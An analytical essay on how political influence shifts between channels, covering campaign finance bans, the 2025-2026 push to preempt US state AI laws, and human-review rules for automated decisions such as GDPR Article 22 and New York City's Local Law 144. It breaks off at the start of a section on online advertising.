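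*Citizens United* provides a test because it ended bans on corporate election spending in 23 states. Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022) could not identify any effects on those states' tax rates, tax breaks or tax revenue over the next ten years. Other estimates suggest the ruling cut the top corporate tax rate by about 4%, so the matter is unsettled. Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022) found that both workers' income and income from capital rose in the affected states, more politicians lost their seats or left, and regulation became lighter. They think new political money increased competition and led to policies that benefited more people than lobbying does. The economic effects were stronger among companies that had not been politically active before. One possible explanation is that active companies already had other ways to be heard, so the bans had mostly restrained companies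 that did not.

France's unexpected 1995 ban on corporate donations to campaigns also changed what voters heard. ProMarket's *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (2026) describes research that used text analysis of candidates' messages. After the ban, candidates talked less about local politics and more about national issues, and many used more extreme rhetoric, which resembles the polarization that La Raja and Schaffner fear. Votes alone are therefore an incomplete measure of influence over campaigns, since a donor might affect what candidates discuss without changing who wins.

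### Lobbying, jobs, charity and issue campaigns

A company that cannot donate more may hire lobbyists instead. Donations and lobbying are then substitutes, and capping one increases the other. But if donations mainly help the company's lobbyists get meetings, the two are complements, and a cap on donations can reduce lobbying too, making the displacement ratio negative.

Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) found strong evidence that companies substitute lobbying for contributions when contributions are limited. They used variation within each company's giving to distinguish companies constrained by the limits from those that were not. The constrained companies spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle, which is more than 100 times the contribution limit. If the limit caused all of that increase, it greatly raised these companies' total political spending.

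The result measures dollars rather than influence, and its size is a reason for caution. A company is unlikely to need half a million dollars of lobbying to replace the goodwill from one extra $5,000 donation. An important bill before Congress might instead lead it both to give the maximum and to lobby harder. Comparing the same company across candidates and elections reduces this problem but may not remove it.

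When campaign money is restricted, politicians can also turn to other rewards. *Campaign finance legislation and the supply-side of the revolving door* (Weschle 2019) studies politicians who leave office for private sector jobs. Looser campaign finance rules increase spending on behalf of incumbents, which makes staying in office more attractive than leaving. Stricter rules would then make private sector jobs more tempting, and the hope of getting one may influence a politician well before leaving office.

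Corporate charity is harder to trace. A company can give to a museum or hospital that a legislator cares about, much as donors in California made behested payments at officials' request. The Cato Institute's *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, which summarizes research by Fremeth and colleagues, suggests that shifts into targeted philanthropy and independent spending may be as important as the shift into lobbying. This is a conjecture based on the lobbying results, however, and a donation might also be ordinary generosity or add to the company's political giving rather than replace it.

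Donors can also address voters outside elections. *Quasi Campaign Finance* (Stephanopoulos, 2020) uses its title as a term for spending on messages that are not about an election but influence politicians because they expect one. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group funded by the Koch brothers and their network, spends over $100 million a year. It sends activists door to door to argue for lower taxes and less regulation. When a state considers expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, the group runs advertisements and organizes rallies. Legislators can see that a group able to mobilize voters over Medicaid could do so again at the next election.

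Such messages don't seem to change public opinion much, but they do affect legislators. Stephanopoulos cites a field experiment in which an e-mail campaign influenced how legislators voted in two pivotal roll calls. He estimates that spending on such messages is about $750 million a year or somewhat more, compared with roughly $3 billion each for ordinary campaign finance and lobbying. He describes this spending as a partial substitute for campaign money and says it grows when the law restricts donations more heavily. It would be difficult to cap because officials would have to decide which messages count and keep up with new groups. He prefers disclosure and public subsidies.

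### Money that nobody has to report

No American law requires disclosure of quasi campaign finance, so researchers who add up donations, lobbying and independent spending will miss it and underestimate displacement. Suppose a cap removes 100 units of influence and researchers find 40 of them in other channels. They will report a displacement ratio of 0.4. If donors regained another 30 through groups that disclose nothing, the true ratio is 0.7. La Raja and Schaffner's data have a gap of this kind. They used 20 states because those had relatively good disclosure, but some of these states still did not require groups to report advertisements that target voters before an election without telling them how to vote.

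Hall's and Harvey's studies largely avoid this problem because they measure election results, which reflect hidden money as well as reported money. But they cannot detect influence that doesn't change who wins. For example, a company could regain all the influence it lost by giving to both parties or having a lobbyist rewrite a paragraph of a bill, without changing any election result.

Comparisons between states can also exaggerate how much a ban reduces political money overall. National groups spend on state races, so money that a ban drives out of one state may raise spending in the states used for comparison.

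A donor may not need to spend anything to influence a legislator. According to La Raja and Schaffner, members of Congress speak of "trimming their sails" because they expect outside groups to attack them at the next election. If a legislator changes a vote for that reason, the group does not need to run an attack advertisement, and even perfect disclosure would show no spending.

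## The effort to override US state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 the Trump administration, its allies in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to replace state AI laws with a lighter national rule. When federal law overrides state law, it is called *preemption*. The effort has involved many more channels of influence than the one or two that most studies of political money follow at a time.

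The effort began with the 2025 budget bill, to which Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A later version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program for expanding broadband. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

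That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, did not reject preemption in principle. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that she wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state laws.

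By November 19, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Cruz and others hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they fell short again, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law, so he had to work through federal agencies and their money. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave out these tasks:

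- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose BEAD money not needed for building networks.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
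- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption proposal for Congress. It would leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and the states' own use of AI.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but work at Commerce and the two commissions had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The proposal for Congress, a four-page National Policy Framework, came out on March 20. It was nonbinding and left the decision to Congress, which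 had already twice declined to act.

The order does not seem to have discouraged the states. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits.

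### How Colorado came to rewrite its law

Trump's order named only one state law as an example of the problem, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the act before it took effect on June 30. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. This was the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in June missed this and reported no sign that the White House had gone to court. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act.

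The new law is much narrower. It does not require companies to prevent discrimination, carry out annual impact assessments or report problems to the state's attorney general (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements.

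The lawsuit probably did not cause this result, because Colorado was already moving to change the act before xAI sued. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024. In August 2025, before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), a working group that Polis convened published its proposed rewrite on March 17, three weeks before the lawsuit. The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the act had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The replacement passed by 34 votes to 1 in the state senate and 57 to 6 in the house.

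Federal pressure may still have contributed, because Trump had singled out Colorado three months before the working group published its draft. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the administration's campaign as one sign of the wider worry about overregulation that led to the rewrite. But lobbying within Colorado probably did more than the lawsuit, since Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that the original act would drive business out of the state.

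The lawsuit did delay enforcement. On April 27 the court approved a pause that both sides had requested. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in that legislative session, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the new law until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file. Companies have to comply from January 1, 2027, but there may be a period when nobody can penalize them for not complying.

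### The FTC's argument and the FRONTIER Act

On July 1, more than three months after the deadline in Trump's order, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argues that people expect an AI system to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal may be violating the federal ban on deceptive practices. A state law that requires such steering would conflict with that ban, and federal law would override it.

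The FTC used Colorado as its example, but Colorado had repealed its duty to prevent discrimination seven weeks earlier. The FTC also conceded in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may be able to avoid deception by telling people truthfully what its model is meant to do. A company that did so could apparently obey both state and federal law, which weakens the claim that they conflict. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. It also argued that the policy would violate free speech by having the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate.

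Congress can preempt state law, and in June a bipartisan group in the House published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On July 23, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who led the drafting, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require the developers of the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The House referred the bill to committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after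 that.

By then, supporters of preemption had changed their aim. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right research group, told Roll Call that the main objection had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing". To attract Democrats, supporters had to accept new federal duties for the largest AI companies and leave most state laws alone.

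### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue mainly that many different state laws are hard to obey. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of laws that require a website to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He expects small companies to suffer most, and some to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told NPR, in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that laws from Democratic states were becoming a muddled national standard by default. If he is right, people in other states live under rules their own representatives never voted on.

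Opponents doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it overrode. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would lead to inaction, because states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had acted while Congress stalled. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks states can test different approaches and respond faster. He objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

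The two sides partly agree. Schruers said that he did not want preemption for its own sake, and Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. They disagree most about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than the federal one. Forbidding stricter state rules would give companies a single standard, but it would also take away one way voters have had some success in regulating AI and leave them more dependent on Congress.

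### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC, favors light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Half of its money came from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, according to Scripps News.

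Reports give very different sums for these groups, partly because they count different things. Leading the Future announced early on that it had $140 million in commitments. Scripps News, working from federal records, put the group's funding at $125 million, and NDTV Profit reported after the election that the group had spent at least $54 million. A commitment may also fall through, as when Brockman gave $25 million and then canceled a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested.

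| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, as reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary in June. Reports attribute the $8 million spent against him either to Leading the Future or to Think Big, an affiliate that gets most of its funds from Leading the Future. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. But the race mobilized advocates of AI safety and embarrassed some of Leading the Future's donors. Brockman said he would not give again, and so did the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading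 the Future had named.

In November Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Its win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It lost more than $4.1 million on a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Public First's winners included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had shaped their states' AI laws. Public opinion may have mattered more than either group, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

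Friendly legislators are still useful to Leading the Future because stopping a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. Blocking bills can protect AI companies from new federal rules, but it cannot override state laws, because preemption requires Congress to pass a law.

### Was this displacement?

The early timing fits displacement. Supporters of preemption turned to the defense bill after they lost in the budget bill, and Trump signed his order the same month Congress passed the defense bill without preemption. He also reused the threat to withhold broadband money. If the moratorium had become law, Trump would have had much less reason to sign his order, and xAI would have had much less reason to sue.

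From December 2025, however, the channels were used at the same time. The order started work on lawsuits, grant conditions, agency rules and legislation, and the super PACs were spending money in the same months. No one had restricted a channel, as a contribution limit does. The Senate had rejected one proposal, but its supporters were free to bring another, and did. This looks more like persistence after a defeat than donors getting around a cap.

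The people involved only partly overlapped. Cruz led the attempts in Congress and stood beside Trump at the signing of the order. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, helped write the March framework. But xAI brought its own lawsuit, Trahan wanted federal regulation as well as a national standard, and Anthropic funded the other side in the election campaign.

Their motives differed too. Trump's order cites competition with foreign adversaries, the burden on start-ups and "ideological bias" in AI models. The Justice Department (2026) challenged Colorado's original act only on constitutional equal protection grounds, because the act made companies guard against unintentional racial disparities but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI made a similar argument, and also claimed that the act was vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado and forced it to change Grok's answers.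 Any company, whatever its politics, could use these objections against many kinds of state regulation. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor and a political rival of Trump, accused him of using the order to enrich himself and his associates.

Through the new channels, the moratorium's supporters have regained little of what they lost in the Senate. The moratorium would have held back state AI laws nationwide for ten years. So far, supporters have a pause in the enforcement of one state's law, and it is unclear how much they contributed to that law's rewriting. Nobody can calculate a displacement ratio from this, but it seems to be far below 1.

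By early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had overridden a state AI law, and the FTC's statement was still a proposal. Colorado adopted final rules for its new law in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Democrats had won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. With these changes, the leading preemption bill would preserve the strict state laws that the campaign had set out to remove. The bill may still not pass, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto what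 Congress sends him. On December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

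## Rules that require a human to review automated decisions

Colorado's new law lets people who get a bad result from an automated system ask for a human review. Many governments have adopted some version of this rule because it seems to let an agency or company use software while a person stays in charge. But the rule covers only the final decision. By then, someone has already chosen what the software looks for, which cases it flags, what the reviewer sees, how long she gets for each case, and what happens if she does nothing. The people who make these earlier choices can keep most of the influence over outcomes, even if a human signs every decision.

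### Thresholds and reviewers

Suppose a welfare agency receives 10,000 claims. Software scores how likely each claim is to be invalid, and the agency flags every claim that scores above a threshold and pays the rest automatically. By law, a human must review each flagged claim before the agency can deny it. The reviewers have 250 hours in total, and they overturn 5% of the flags.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
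|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 500 | 2,000 |
| Flags overturned by reviewers | 25 | 100 |
| Claims denied | 475 | 1,900 |
| Review time per claim | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Lowering the threshold adds 1,425 denials, while the reviewers overturn 25 flags before the change and 100 after it. To bring denials back down to 475, the reviewers would have to overturn 1,525 of the 2,000 flags, or about 76%, with a quarter of the time for each claim.

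Reviewers who examined the files carefully would probably not keep overturning 5%. The extra 1,500 claims have lower scores, so the evidence against them is weaker. If the reviewers overturned 40% of those and 5% of the original 500, the agency would deny 1,375 claims, and the lower threshold would still have changed 900 outcomes. An override rate that stays flat when the threshold falls therefore suggests that the reviewers may not be looking closely. Reviewers also can't correct mistakes in claims that never reach them.

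The example also gives a rough displacement ratio of 0.95. Without the review rule, the agency would have denied all 2,000 flagged claims at the lower threshold. The rule gives those decisions to human reviewers, who still deny 1,900 of the claims. This ratio is an upper limit, because the reviewers might have denied many of the same claims without seeing a flag. The agency could test this by giving some reviewers the same files with the flags removed. A large influence by the software is not always harmful, since many of the denied claims may have been invalid.

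### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the organization must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their view, and contest the decision.

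Rules that restrict only decisions made "solely" by machine leave a large gap. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found that 20 had this limit. Read literally, these policies don't apply once any human takes part, so an organization can escape them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Many of the most controversial public systems, such as those used in criminal courts and child welfare, already had a human making the final decision, so the restriction did not affect them. European and British regulators have tried to close the gap by advising that human involvement must be meaningful, not token.

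In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed it in another way. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

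If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 would have protected OQ very little. The bank would have counted as the decision-maker, so SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method, and a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU found that this reading would risk letting organizations circumvent Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, even if nobody has complained.

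The judgment applies the legal test to the step that determines the result, even if it isn't the last step. By the same reasoning, a flag that leads to denial 95% of the time could count as the welfare agency's decision, no matter who signs the letter. But the judgment depends on how lenders use the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank that wants to keep its scores outside Article 22 could give its loan officers more discretion, which would increase human influence if they used it. It could also give them discretion only on paper, with the same targets and few minutes per application as before.

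### Article 14 and the recent changes in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

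These duties give a reviewer better tools, but they don't specify how often she should disagree or how much time she must have. Article 14 doesn't set the threshold either, although other parts of the AI Act require developers to manage risks and test accuracy. In May 2026 the EU's Parliament and Council also agreed to delay the main duties for high-risk systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems used in areas such as employment and education now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

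A companion proposal from the European Commission would have rewritten Article 22 itself. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would let a company treat automating a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have been unpersuaded, because EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft dropped the change. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the Parliament has a position too (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply until the talks finish.

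Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further. It counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having someone approve decisions without reviewing them should no longer be enough to avoid the rules. But the act also allows many more solely automated decisions. An organization can generally automate a decision that doesn't rely on sensitive data, such as health records, if it tells the person affected and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

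Under a prohibition, the organization must find an exception before it automates the decision, whereas the new British rule relies on the person affected to notice a problem and complain. Green criticizes this kind of safeguard because many people lack the knowledge or means to use it, and because the harm may already have happened by the time a human looks at the case. For example, a family that loses a benefit in March may be unable to pay the rent in April if a reviewer doesn't restore the money until June.

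### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias each year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't require a human to review each decision, but whether it applies depends on how much of the decision the employer leaves to humans.

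The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection decided that a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the software, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the law probably no longer applies, even though the software is the same and its weight has fallen by only seven percentage points.

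Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). That fall, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

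The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. Many had probably decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such a claim without knowing how a company weighs its evidence, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

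The study cannot give a displacement ratio, because outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that changed its weights to escape the law from one that had always relied mainly on interviews. In at least one case, the law reduced the use of software. A company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market would fail this test, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Financial incentives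 help explain why clients withhold audits. The maximum fine under the law is about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a bad audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The city did little to find out which employers were covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement that called its system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. When the department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, it found one problem, while the Comptroller's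 staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

This is good evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show how many employers escaped the definition, because all 32 companies had published something. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. So an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply will probably still face little risk, because applicants rarely know enough to complain.

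### How reviewers behave

Even if a law covers the right decisions, reviewers still have to notice when the software is wrong, and some rarely disagree with it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. At that rate, the reviewers in the welfare example would overturn about 12 of 2,000 flags. Accurate software could also explain the low rate, but clerks reportedly lacked time to consider the results and feared trouble with their superiors if they changed them.

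Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent even less time on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that were not on a list approved for the patient's condition, and a doctor could then sign off on the denials in batches. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine care and could not prevent treatment, because the review took place after the patient had been treated. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so whoever wrote the list had made nearly all of those decisions.

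More time and training may not be enough. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. The experiment was small and used invented cases, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been taught about its weaknesses.

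Green reviewed earlier research and found the same problem in many settings. People given automated advice miss problems the system hasn't flagged and follow its recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system believed they were correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match.

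American judges, by contrast, often depart from automated recommendations. Many courts use software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and when judges depart from its recommendation, they tend to detain people the software recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges kept their influence, but Green counts their decisions as evidence that human discretion often makes outcomes worse.

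That conclusion depends on what the review is for. The judges failed as overseers if it is meant to reduce errors and bias, but they came closer to succeeding if it is meant to keep people in control, because the software did not decide for them. Supporters of review requirements usually want both and tend to assume that a human with real control will also correct the software's mistakes. The evidence from American courts is a strong reason to measure control separately from errors and bias.

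### When human review changes the outcome

The best counterexample in Green's article comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect to help call workers decide which families to investigate. A technical fault once gave the workers incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records. A welfare reviewer who sees only a red flag and a score can't make that comparison.

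Review can also matter a great deal after a decision. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance program for older people, often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organization, found that patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. Not all of these refusals involved software, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the 82% can't be applied to all refusals. But it shows that review can reverse many decisions when someone has a reason to argue and can supply new evidence.

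Appeals do little for people who don't file them. If 12% of people who are refused appeal and 82% of them win, appeals reverse about 10% of all refusals. Making appeals easier might raise that share, but an insurer that loses on appeal can still keep the rule that produced the refusals.

Another argument for human review doesn't depend on accuracy. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, and some decisions require judgment about circumstances that its designers did not foresee. If a claimant missed a deadline because she was in the hospital, a reviewer can hear her explanation and act on it, which would not be possible just by setting a better threshold. Green accepts that this kind of discretion is valuable, and he doesn't want agencies to respond to his findings by removing the humans and trusting the software. He objects that governments use the promise of human review to justify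 systems they should not have adopted, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

### Regulating the earlier decisions

Green would therefore have governments justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why software is suitable for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that people can oversee this kind of system well and that the software improves their decisions. The public would then examine the explanation, and the agency could not use the system until it was approved through a democratic process. In the welfare example, the public would see the choice between flagging 500 people and flagging 2,000 before anyone lost a benefit.

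Green's process would also be slow, and approval might become a formality if few people read the documents. An agency could get approval for one threshold and later change it, so the rule would have to treat a significant change as a new decision. Green designed the process for governments, and a private employer or bank has no comparable public body to approve its software.

Under both the SCHUFA judgment and Local Law 144, whether a private company is covered depends on how heavily it relies on a score, but in New York the employer decides this for itself and outsiders cannot check. A city could instead require audits of any tool that ranks or rejects applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. More employers with harmless tools would have to pay for audits, but a missing audit would be much easier to recognize as a violation, especially if employers had to file their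 reports in one public register. Lawmakers could also place duties on the companies that build the tools, since those companies usually control the data an auditor needs. New York City could not easily do this because many of them are based elsewhere.

An organization can also test its reviewers directly. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners notice. A welfare agency could add 100 claims it knows are valid to the ones its software has flagged, and make sure that no real claimant loses money if a reviewer gets one wrong. If the reviewers approved 90 of them, a 5% override rate on the other flagged claims would be fairly reassuring. If they approved only 5, the agency would know that the low override rate was little evidence that its software was good. It could repeat the test after giving reviewers more time per claim,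 or hiding the software's score until they had read the file, to see which change helped.

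## Privacy rules and the market for online advertising

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, but the regulation also limits how companies collect and share personal data, which online advertising depends on. Privacy rules have made it harder for companies to share data with one another, but they have done much less to restrict what a company learns from its own users. Critics therefore claim that the rules have moved power from small companies to Google, Meta and Apple.

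Suppose a woman reads a review of hiking boots on the website of a small outdoor magazine. The page makes her browser contact a dozen or so companies besides the magazine. One of them, a supply-side platform, offers the ad space beside the article on an ad exchange, a marketplace for advertising. It sends bidders the address of the page and an identifier from a *cookie*, a small text file on her computer. Demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. One of them recognizes the identifier from an online shop where she looked at boots the day before, so it bids more than it would for a stranger, and the shop's ad appears on her screen. If she buys the boots a week later, a measurement company links the purchase to the ad. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025), a French competition ruling against Apple, describes several more kinds of company that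 may take part in such a sale.

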